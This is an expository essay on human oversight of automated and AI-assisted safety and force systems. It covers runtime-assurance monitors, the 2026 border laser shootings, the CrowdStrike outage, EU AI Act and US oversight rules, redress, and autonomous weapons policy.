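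A run time assurance system has a complex controller, a backup controller and a monitor. Many times a second, the complex controller proposes a command, such as "fly north at 15 metres a second". The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits if the command went ahead. If so, the command goes through; if not, the monitor switches to the backup, which does something simple that engineers have already checked, such as braking to a hover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a working example, Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

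ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this arrangement for aircraft. The 2017 edition dealt with unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended the method to aircraft in general. Developers have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup are reliable enough for the hazard, but they need not show the same for the complex function. This suits neural networks, because developers can do the demanding proof on a small program that a person can read, rather than on the network.

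In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed that engineers don't have to verify the backup in advance. Instead, the monitor can check the backup's plan while the system runs and fall back on the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

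#### When to switch

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge of the design. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. For a drone that must not cross a boundary, it needs a distance of at least

*speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)*

At 15 metres a second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds before the brakes take effect, the drone covers 7.5 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 225 ÷ 6 = 37.5 metres. The monitor must therefore start the handover at least 45 metres before the boundary.

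A real system needs a margin larger than 45 metres. If the monitor checks five times a second, the drone may travel 3 metres between checks, and its position may be wrong by 5 metres, which raises the margin to 53 metres. If wind weakens the braking to 2 m/s², that alone raises the original 45 metres to about 64. At 5 metres a second the drone needs less than 7 metres, so a drone that patrols close to a fence should fly slowly.

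For more complicated movements, the monitor can calculate every position the system could reach in the next few seconds and switch if any of them is outside the limits. This is safer than checking only the most likely path, but it takes control away more often.

The system also needs a rule for returning control from the backup to the complex controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control for good. A gust of wind that triggered the backup could then end a drone's patrol for the night, and an intruder might find a way to trigger it deliberately. Phan and colleagues return control to the complex controller when it is safe and retrain it on the commands that caused trouble. Retraining during a patrol would worry a buyer who had paid for thousands of test trials of the original controller, but the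 drone could return control without retraining, for example once it was 80 metres inside the boundary.

#### Errors the monitor cannot see

The drone's monitor needs only a position, a speed and a line on a map. A monitor for an anti-drone gun would have to distinguish a drone from a helicopter, which the complex software has just failed to do. A program simple enough to verify probably cannot do this from video, so the monitor would likely have to be another neural network, which engineers would find as hard to verify as the first.

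This problem is easier for cars, which should brake for almost anything solid in their path. A backup sensor can therefore help by detecting an object without identifying it. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception in this way. Security systems, however, act on what an object is and sometimes on what a person intends, neither of which a distance measurement can show.

A monitor can use indirect evidence instead. It might block any shot at an object that is larger than a car, flies above a certain height or transmits an aircraft signal. These rules are easy to test, but each has gaps. Suppose one rescue helicopter in 50 flies without a working transmitter. An interlock that relied on the signal alone would let through at least one wrong shot in 50, which is 40 times the rate the power station's owner would accept in the earlier example.

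The architecture also depends on the backup having a safe action to take. A drone can usually hover safely, but for a missile battery under attack, neither firing nor holding fire is safe, and even a perfect monitor would only choose between them faster. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) claims only that the monitor restricts a learnt controller to the conditions in which its safety argument holds. Uncertain perception is one source of gaps in that argument.

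### The border lasers of February 2026

In February 2026, US agencies twice fired an anti-drone laser near the Texas border at targets that were probably not threats. Both times, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civilian airspace, restricted flights nearby. The weapon was the Army's AMP-HEL, a vehicle-mounted, 20-kilowatt version of AeroVironment's LOCUST laser system.

CBP staff fired first, near Fort Bliss on the edge of El Paso, using a laser borrowed from the Pentagon. The Trump administration said that cartel drones had entered US airspace. The Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone* reported that two unnamed officials told The Washington Post the target was probably a balloon. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser hit nothing.

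*Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026) reports that the laser was used before a planned meeting between the FAA and the Pentagon to review the risks. The FAA then announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet, but lifted it after about eight hours. The FAA could not switch off the laser, so it kept aircraft away. This was a safe state of a kind, but it stranded travellers in a city of nearly 700,000 people.

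Two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso, shot down a small drone that belonged to CBP. This probably happened on Wednesday 25 February, the date given in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). The Los Angeles Times gives Thursday, but people cited by Insurance Journal (2026) said the FAA learned of the shooting on Wednesday, after it had happened. The FAA widened an existing flight restriction, but this did not affect commercial flights.

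#### What people did and what the machine did

The public evidence suggests that people made both decisions. A Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said that CBP had not told the military about its drone and that troops suspected a threat and used the laser. AeroVironment says that an operator must press a "fire" button. The system then runs a series of automatic checks, any of which can block the shot, according to the company's description in C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

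The CBP drone and balloon cases both look like failures of identification and coordination with a human in the loop. Nobody has said publicly whether tracking software labelled the CBP drone as hostile or the balloon as a drone. If it did, automation bias may have played a part, but without such evidence it would be wrong to call either case a failure of autonomy.

The automatic checks could easily have worked as designed and still let the laser fire. AeroVironment lists checks that the laser points away from protected zones, that it has locked onto a target and that its parts and safety switches are in order, but none that identifies who owns the target. A list of friendly drones might have saved the drone at Fort Hancock, but only if CBP had put it on the list, and CBP had not even told the soldiers it was flying.

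A stricter rule would disarm the laser unless every agency in the area had confirmed its flights within the past hour. A forgotten message would then prevent the laser from firing instead of causing it to fire at the wrong target. But a single missing confirmation could leave the border undefended, so someone would have to follow up on late replies.

#### The tests and what followed

On 7 and 8 March, the Pentagon and the FAA tested a counter-drone laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) reports that the laser suddenly shut down while tracking a simulated target without firing. Testers eventually found that it had detected an aircraft approaching Albuquerque, many miles away, within about one degree of its line of sight. One degree spans about 175 metres at 10 kilometres and 1,750 metres at 100 kilometres,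 so distant aircraft will come that close to the line of sight fairly often.

The officer who described the episode reasonably took it as proof that the safety mechanism works. But the laser could not have reached that aircraft, so in a real attack the same shutdown would have protected nobody and given the drone more time.

Testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser shuts down when it detects ADS-B, the position signal that airliners broadcast. This is good evidence about airliners, but the feature would probably not have stopped either shot in the February incidents, because balloons transmit nothing and FAA rules generally bar small drones from broadcasting ADS-B. The signal is also unencrypted, so an attacker might be able to fake it to keep the laser from firing.

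In a separate test, firing the laser at a Boeing 767 fuselage for up to eight seconds from the weapon's maximum effective range caused no structural damage. A low-flying aircraft could be much closer. The officer said testers fired from various distances, but the military has not released the results. An intact fuselage also does not rule out injury to a pilot's eyes.

On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced a safety agreement with the Pentagon and said that the laser posed no "undue risk to passenger aircraft". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) reported that officials declined to release the text. C4ISRNET noted that the agreement does not appear to settle who has the final say when the agencies' responsibilities overlap. That gap matters more than the fuselage test because the February dispute was partly about authority. The Jerusalem Post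 reported that the Pentagon and CBP had told congressional aides they believed they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell wrote that the first deployment "likely violated the law".

The military began using the laser again in late August. Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) said it had destroyed three drones, which it judged hostile because they were directly supporting activities that threatened US personnel. Judging a drone by what it is doing should be safer than treating every unknown drone as a threat, though it takes longer.

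By 7 September the total was 11, and officials said drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had fallen by about 75 per cent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. They also described regular coordination with the FAA. The laser may well be deterring smugglers, but two weeks of the military's own figures are not enough to tell whether they have stopped flying drones or moved elsewhere.

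### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The laser crews could talk to the people who might have corrected them. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them could not then receive the fix remotely.

CrowdStrike's software detects attacks on a computer and blocks them automatically. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where malicious software has trouble removing it but one fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July the company sent out new detection data. According to the company's analysis, published that August, the data required the software to examine 21 values when it had only 20. The software tried to read the missing value from memory it was not allowed to read, and Windows crashed. The program that checked new data before release had also been written on the assumption that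 there would be 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the data after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it. Most of the others crashed each time they started, before they could fetch the corrected version. A few recovered after repeated restarts. For the rest, someone generally had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file, often after finding a long key to unlock the encrypted disk. If all 8.5 million affected computers had needed 15 minutes each, the total would have been about 2.1 million hours. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 per cent of the affected software was running again after ten days.

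A better safe state would have been for a computer that crashed twice in a row to start with the previous day's detection data, losing only one day's improvements. Starting with no protection would also have got hospitals and airlines working again, but attackers could then have disabled the software by crashing a computer twice.

#### Staged release and rollback

Before the crash, customers could run an older version of CrowdStrike's program so that others would encounter any faults in the new one first. That option did not cover detection data, which went to every customer at once. CrowdStrike has since released the data in stages and let customers decide when to receive it. It also added a check that stops the software from reading a value that does not exist.

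A company can send an update to 0.1 per cent of its computers, then to 1 per cent, 10 per cent and finally all of them, with an hour between stages. If CrowdStrike had done this with the 8.5 million computers, about 8,500 would have received the faulty data in the first hour. They would have crashed within minutes, and the company could have stopped there. The drawback is that the last computers wait three hours for protection against a new attack. A company will want an emergency route that skips the stages, but should limit it to updates that respond to an attack already under way, because staff will otherwise be tempted to use it for routine ones.

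In 2025, Microsoft added a recovery feature to Windows 11 for computers that keep crashing on startup. It lets them connect to the internet from a separate recovery system and download a fix, but this requires a working network connection and an available fix. Microsoft also requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and it has begun moving their software out of the kernel so that a fault is less likely to crash the whole machine. These changes directly address the causes of the 2024 failure.

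Staged release is much better at revealing crashes than missed attacks. If an update made the software miss a type of attack, the first 8,500 computers would keep running normally and the company would send the update to everyone else on schedule. To catch that error, the company could run harmless simulated attacks on the first group and hold back the next stage until the software detected them.

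## Oversight and redress in civil law

An owner has little reason to pay for thousands of tests or a safer fallback unless a law or contract requires them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed civil law on the subject. It bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies a system that detects people for border control as high-risk because its output can lead immediately to detention or refusal of entry, "with limited time and a limited ability to contest". The Commission's page of examples, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, includes surveillance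 towers whose alerts trigger patrols.

According to the European Commission, a system's classification depends on what the system is for, so a provider (the company that develops it) cannot avoid the rules by requiring human involvement. The rules do not apply if the provider shows that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as cleaning up video without detecting anyone.

Statewatch's *Annex I* sets out the policing uses, most of which involve judging individuals, such as whether someone is likely to offend. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* places weapon detection, along with gunshot sensors, outside both the policing and the biometric categories. A European school could therefore probably buy a system like Kenwood's without triggering any high-risk duties. Although the software detects objects, the police pointed their guns at the boy holding the object it detected.

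| System | High-risk in the Commission's draft reading? | Must two people confirm a match? |
|---|---|---|
| Border tower whose alerts send out patrols | Yes | No |
| The same tower used only for search and rescue | No | No |
| Live face recognition of passers-by | Yes | Yes, unless the law exempts the police or border force |
| Face recognition at a stadium entrance to keep out banned fans | No | No |
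| Camera that detects weapons | No | No |

According to the European Commission's *Biometrics*, identification at the stadium is not "remote" because fans actively step up to the camera. Some distinctions look easy to exploit. Software that spots a fighting stance is outside the policing list, but a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" counts as emotion recognition, which is high-risk, and a vendor could describe much the same product either way.

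The exemption for rescue systems spares lifesaving equipment some paperwork, but it also leaves rescue towers without an accuracy requirement under this part of the Act, even though a tower could fail to detect someone dying of thirst. This part does cover a tower used for both rescue and border control. It does not cover most automatic network defences, because the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the rules on critical infrastructure.

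The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An army's air-defence battery is clearly exempt. A surveillance tower that helps border police control migration should not be, even if soldiers also see its images. However, a government could try to avoid the rules by classifying all border surveillance as national security.

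#### When the rules start

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems in service by then are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

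The deadline is different for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A border force that installs a tower in November 2027 could therefore run it for about two years and nine months before the tower has to comply. Before the Omnibus, eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, gave 31 December 2030 as the deadline for AI components of those databases.

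Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard has been published so far, on how companies manage quality. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standards on human oversight and on accuracy were still working drafts early in 2026.

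### What the Act asks of overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

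Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak, since planted errors misled even the doctors who had trained to evaluate AI advice. A provider could add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and change very little.

#### The two-person check

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The recitals allow one of them to be the system's operator.

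Officers in the early London trials missed 47 per cent of known false alerts. If a second officer had checked each match separately and made independent errors, the two would both have missed only 22 per cent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because officers are likely to misjudge the same faces. Two officers will also wrongly reject more correct matches than one, and more wanted people would walk away during the second check.

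National or EU lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exception covers the authorities most likely to detain someone because of a match. It makes sense when a suspect is about to disappear into a crowd, but not when the person is already in a police station and a second look would take a minute. A narrower exception would let one officer make the stop but require a second officer to confirm the match before an arrest.

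#### Accuracy and fail-safe plans

Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, if necessary with backups or fail-safe plans. The matching recital, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 75*, describes a fail-safe plan as a way to interrupt operation safely when something abnormal happens or the system leaves set boundaries.

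Buyers would at least get accuracy figures, which American schools often lack for their gun detectors. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and a provider could state one overall figure that hides a high miss rate. The recital also assumes that the system can stop safely, but a perimeter defence under attack often can't.

### Does a stop button satisfy Article 14?

Suppose a European border force buys a tower that alerts a remote agent. If the software mistakes a farmer for a smuggler, the agent may have time to call the patrol back. But the tower's stop button won't recall the patrol, because it only stops the camera.

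If the software mistakes a person for a deer and sends nothing, agents have no output to reverse. They could still meet the requirement to notice unexpected performance if the tower regularly sent them a random sample of images it had not flagged. This would be difficult with a tower that sends only alerts to save bandwidth.

The harder case is a machine that acts before anyone can respond. At a border crossing, for example, software might scan approaching lorries for hidden people and raise a steel barrier from the road two seconds after it finds some. A false alarm could kill the driver. An officer has a stop button but could not realistically press it in time.

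Article 14 can be read in two ways. It requires "effective" oversight that prevents or minimises risk, which a stop button does not provide if operators cannot press it in time. But it also says that oversight should be commensurate with the system's autonomy and context, so a provider could argue that a fast system needs less of it. No court has decided between these readings because the rules do not apply yet. I think the first is better, because under the second a provider could weaken its duty by making the system faster.

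The barrier could still be allowed under the first reading. If the officer took as long as the operator with the 20-second veto, the window would have to last 41 seconds for 95 per cent of vetoes to arrive in time. In that time a lorry travels about 570 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, or 340 metres at 30. The border force could put the scanner that far up the road, although smugglers might then have room to turn round. It could also fit a sensor that keeps the barrier down whenever a vehicle is too close to brake. This would protect the driver without relying on the officer, but it would also let a lorry that close get through.

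An override button can be enough when the action is easy to reverse. If a gate locks two seconds after a false face match, an officer cannot stop it in time but can open it a minute later. A provider that relies on an override button should therefore have to publish how long officers take to use it and how much harm occurs before they do.

### What the United States requires

The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main general policy is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

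The memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. Agencies also had to provide suitable human oversight, a fail-safe where practical, and a way for people to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum excludes national security systems and does not bind schools or local police. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

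The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has treated border towers as outside the strictest category, which an earlier policy labeled "rights-impacting", because they only detect people. It could apply the same reasoning to the newer label, "high-impact". By that reasoning, the tower's alert is not a principal basis for an arrest, because an agent looks at the picture and decides whether to send a patrol. The European Commission's approach of considering what the alerts lead to seems better to me, since the remote agent usually knows only what the tower has sent.

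A January 2025 DHS directive prohibited staff from using AI output as the sole basis for enforcement actions such as arrests. This guards against agents acting on an AI label without looking at the image, but a quick glance might be enough to comply. The rule also does not address missed detections.

Article 14 requires effective human oversight, whereas the law that funds the towers requires CBP to test a tower's autonomy but not whether people can oversee it effectively. Congress could add an oversight test while keeping the towers autonomous, for example by requiring CBP to measure how often agents notice a staged error.

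Contracts govern much of what remains, including error rates, access to logs, notice of software updates and limits on where cameras may point. San Clemente could negotiate because CBP asked its permission to install the tower, but CBP rejected the city's terms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2026). Residents near a tower on federal land do not have even that chance. A contract between an agency and a vendor also rarely gives any rights to a person who is wrongly stopped.

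### The argument over mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In a 2022 paper, he argued that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. An agency can then justify a flawed system it should not have bought by saying that the system is safe because a person is watching it. Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to open that evidence to public review.

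In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a related problem, in which an operator can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Much of the early blame still fell on them.

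Mandatory oversight could make this more likely, because it identifies a person to blame. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that how far the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter if an AI system causes harm. This is fair if the overseer ignored a clear warning, but not to the officer at the lorry barrier, who could follow every instruction and still be too late. The tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the F/A-18 loss may have been in a similar position.

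Defenders of mandatory oversight give reasons that do not depend on people being more accurate than machines. One is dignity, since they see it as degrading for a machine to lock someone up without any person considering their side. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that whoever judges should be someone who could one day be judged in turn, which no machine can be.

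Defenders of human oversight also value discretion. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who writes on law, argued in 2022 that justice for individuals requires someone who can notice what is unusual about a case. A border agent may see that a group the software flagged as suspicious is a family looking for a lost child, a situation the software has no category for. Defenders also want a person to be answerable for the decision, because a machine cannot explain itself to a court or be dismissed.

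These reasons have limits even when there is plenty of time. In 2020, the law professor Aziz Huq argued against a general right to a human decision, partly because human decisions can also be biased and opaque. He proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. Someone wrongly detained might well prefer a machine that is wrong once in 10,000 cases to a sympathetic officer who is wrong once in 100.

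#### When there is no usable window

Green's objection is strongest for a system like the lorry barrier, where the officer prevents almost no errors and the only effect of the oversight may be to make the barrier look safer. But it does not give lawmakers reason to drop the requirement everywhere. The London officers' imperfect checks still spared 16 people a stop. Oversight that works this well is worth keeping, as long as nobody overstates its effect.

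Requiring proof before use also means going without the system's protection until that proof is available. The staged deployment described earlier is a reasonable compromise for reversible actions such as alerts, but it is harder to justify for a barrier that can kill someone on its first day of use.

Human intervention helps protect a person's dignity if an officer comes to the locked gate within a minute, listens and can open it, but not if someone only has two seconds to look at a screen. People can also exercise discretion before or after the system acts. They can write exceptions into the rules beforehand, such as keeping the barrier down for ambulances, or release someone afterwards for a reason the software could not know. Neither helps when an unforeseen case ends in death.

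The case for an answerable person remains strongest, because that person does not need to control the individual action. The official who bought the barrier, set its threshold and accepted a two-second window had months to consider those decisions. Making that official answerable would place the blame on someone who had a real choice and give them a reason to ask for better evidence. It might also make officials too cautious to approve useful systems, so they should answer for unreasonable decisions and not for every bad outcome.

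Employers could adopt a rule that no operator will be disciplined for failing to stop an error unless the employer can show that the operator had the information, authority and time to stop it. To show that there was enough time, employers would need measurements that most agencies have never made.

### What people can do before the system acts

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight, in which people look at patterns over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. A third layer is the enforcement of regulations and contracts. When no one can stop a single action in time, oversight has to rely mostly on systemic review and enforcement.

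The first decision is whether to use the system at all, and someone outside the unit that wants it should have a say. The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. An assessment should also estimate what would happen without the system, since rejecting a surveillance tower can also harm people if nobody else is watching that stretch of desert.

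A named official should then set the alert threshold and record the expected numbers of false alarms and misses. Otherwise an engineer at the vendor may settle a question of public policy by choosing a default. The official should have to approve any later change, including one that arrives in a routine software update.

Watch-lists need the same attention. If false matches rise in proportion to the length of the list, cutting it from 10,000 names to 2,000 removes about 80 per cent of those matches. But the police would stop looking for 8,000 people, so the cut makes sense only if most of them pose little danger.

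A list can also contain errors even when the software works correctly. If a court withdraws a warrant and nobody removes the name, the camera will correctly recognise the person, two officers will confirm the match, and the police will arrest someone they have no reason to hold. Testing the software's accuracy would not reveal this problem. Automatic expiry after, say, 30 days would limit it, but a wanted person would then pass undetected if someone forgot to renew the entry.

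### What people can do afterwards

#### Logs and notice

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the log must include who verified each match, which helps an investigator find out whether the second check happened.

Six months may be too short to reveal a pattern of rare misses, and legal claims can take longer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues list among the laws that apply alongside the AI Act, generally gives people three years to sue. The best evidence for the provider or the claimant may be gone by the time a claim is filed.

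Without a record, it can be impossible to check whether a device caused a mistake, as an American case shows. In 2017 FBI agents raided the wrong house in Atlanta. The agent in charge said his own GPS device had led him there, but nobody could check because he had since thrown it away.

Logs that contain only alerts cannot show what the software missed. To find these errors, an organisation has to keep some images the software did not flag, which means storing pictures of people who did nothing wrong. A small random sample, deleted after an auditor has checked it, would intrude on their privacy much less than a full archive.

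People can challenge a decision only if they know a system was involved. The AI Act requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, but police can delay or limit this notice under a separate directive. Delay is reasonable during an investigation but should have an end date, because a person who never learns of a false match cannot ask for its removal and may be stopped again. Notice does not help people harmed by a missed match, because no decision about them exists.

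#### Independent audit

Providers assess most Annex III systems themselves, although the term "high-risk" suggests more outside checks. According to the European Commission, a border system needs a third-party assessment only if it also falls into one of the biometric categories. A tower that detects people without identifying them would therefore usually not need one, although its false alarms can also bring armed officers.

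An auditor should be able to choose which records to inspect, and should be able to stage tests without warning the operators. Overall error rates should be public, even if the location of a weak spot stays secret.

#### Compensation

The revised directive lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence, and it covers software in products sold from December 2026. But like the safety standards, it was written for products that hurt people physically, and it compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Someone whom police held for a day because of a false match, with no lasting injury, would have to claim against the police under national law.

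In the United States, people can sue the federal government for some wrongs by its employees, but not for many decisions that involve policy judgement, which might include where to put a tower or how to set its threshold. Suing an individual agent is even harder. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper near the Canadian border sue a Border Patrol agent under the Constitution for alleged excessive force. The family from the Atlanta raid won a Supreme Court ruling in June 2025, more than seven years after the raid, but the ruling only sent their case back to a lower court. The students in the Kenwood lawsuit are suing local bodies and a private company, so different rules apply.

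Victims of a missed threat have even less chance of redress. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a woman had no constitutional claim against a town whose police failed to enforce a restraining order before her husband murdered their three daughters. Under the European Court of Human Rights' more generous test, set out in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a state can be liable if it knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life and failed to take reasonable steps.

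An alert that staff received and ignored might help prove that they knew of a threat, while a threat the software never flagged usually would not. Agencies therefore have some incentive to set a high threshold for alerts or keep poor records, and the law should not let them choose what to log.

#### Suspension

Under the AI Act, an organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider. It is better to agree the trigger for suspension beforehand, for example two wrongful detentions in a month, because managers who have just defended a system in public may be slow to switch it off. But if the trigger counts only wrongful detentions, a system that misses most of the people it is meant to find could stay in use.

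Suspending one function is often enough. A school could stop its gun detector from notifying the police and still let the safety staff see the alerts. A border force could lower the lorry barrier permanently and send flagged vehicles to an inspection lane, where a false alarm delays the driver by an hour.

#### Harms that redress cannot repair

How much redress can repair depends on the harm. Money can replace lost wages and a broken door. Opening a gate ends a detention, and correcting a watch-list can prevent the next one. Treatment and an apology may help a teenager who has had guns pointed at him, but will not erase the experience. A government can let a deported person return, but cannot undo what happened to them in the meantime. Nothing done afterwards helps a driver killed by a barrier, or the people killed in an attack that the cameras missed.

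When a person dies in the desert within range of a tower, their relatives may never learn that the tower was there, so a right to complain is of little use to them. An independent auditor could check the tower's recordings after every such death, without waiting for a complaint, to find out whether the software had detected the person but sent no alert.

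## Human control over systems that use force

In the early nineteenth century, English landowners guarded their gardens with spring guns, which fired when someone walked into a wire. In 1825 a spring gun near Bristol shot a 19-year-old in the leg after he climbed a garden wall to fetch a neighbour's escaped peahen. The garden's owner grew valuable tulips and had put up no warning because he wanted to catch a thief. The young man won damages in *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828). By then Parliament had banned most spring guns, though people could still set them inside their houses at night.

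Early defensive weapons could work without an operator because the defender chose the place and waited. The weapon did not have to find or identify a target, as long as only enemies came near. Land and sea mines rely on the same assumption. None of these devices leaves time for a correction, because the trigger that detects the victim also fires the weapon. Modern defences put sensors and software between detection and firing, which might have given a person time to intervene, but fast missiles have removed most of that time.

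### The last gun on a warship

Many warships carry a rapid-firing gun to shoot down missiles that have got past their other defences. The US Navy has used one called Phalanx since 1980. Its search radar finds an object, and its computer checks whether the object's speed and direction match those of a missile that could hit the ship. A second radar then tracks both the object and the bullets, so the computer can correct the gun's aim while it fires up to 75 rounds a second.

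In automatic mode, the gun does all this without approval. The crew decides beforehand when to switch this mode on and which directions to block, and can order the gun to hold fire. In manual mode, the gun still finds and tracks the target, but a sailor has to fire it.

Weapons can make dangerous errors whether they fire automatically or wait for a person's order. In February 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud and hit the Missouri with several rounds. In 1996, the gun on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The crew survived, and investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire too early, so having a person decide did not prevent the error. The deadliest of the three incidents involved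 a gun that did not fire. In 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died.

### A sentry gun in Korea

In 2006, South Korea presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun made by Samsung Techwin, and tested it along the Demilitarized Zone that separates the country from North Korea. Cameras and software detect and track a person, and the system can broadcast a demand for a password through a loudspeaker. A soldier in a command post watches the camera images and can talk to the person.

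Accounts differ on whether a human must decide to shoot. In 2007 the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* quoted a Samsung engineer who thought a human should, but it also reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a human decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said that the guns could watch but not fire automatically. Both accounts may be right if the maker designed such a mode and the army did not install or use it. South Korea has not released enough information to settle the question.

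The automatic mode would depend on the old assumption that anyone who approaches is an enemy. In October 2012, a North Korean soldier who wanted to defect climbed the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks before anyone noticed him. An automatic gun might have killed him, but the human sentries failed to spot him, and he could have been an attacker. A gun that detected him and left the decision to fire to a soldier would have been better than either. A person on foot also takes minutes to cross open ground, so the guards would have had time to talk to him. Speed is therefore a weak reason to let a gun fire automatically at people, though it is a strong one for defense against missiles.

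### US Directive 3000.09

The main current U.S. policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this definition even though the crew can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

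The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people take this to mean that a human must be in the loop. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required someone to authorise each engagement, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was wrong. An essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks notes that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding to switch on a system's automatic mode, without ever seeing the target.

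The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. Testers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. Before the military fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming also helps when an enemy finds a weakness, but a unit under attack will want the fix before anyone has retested the weapon.

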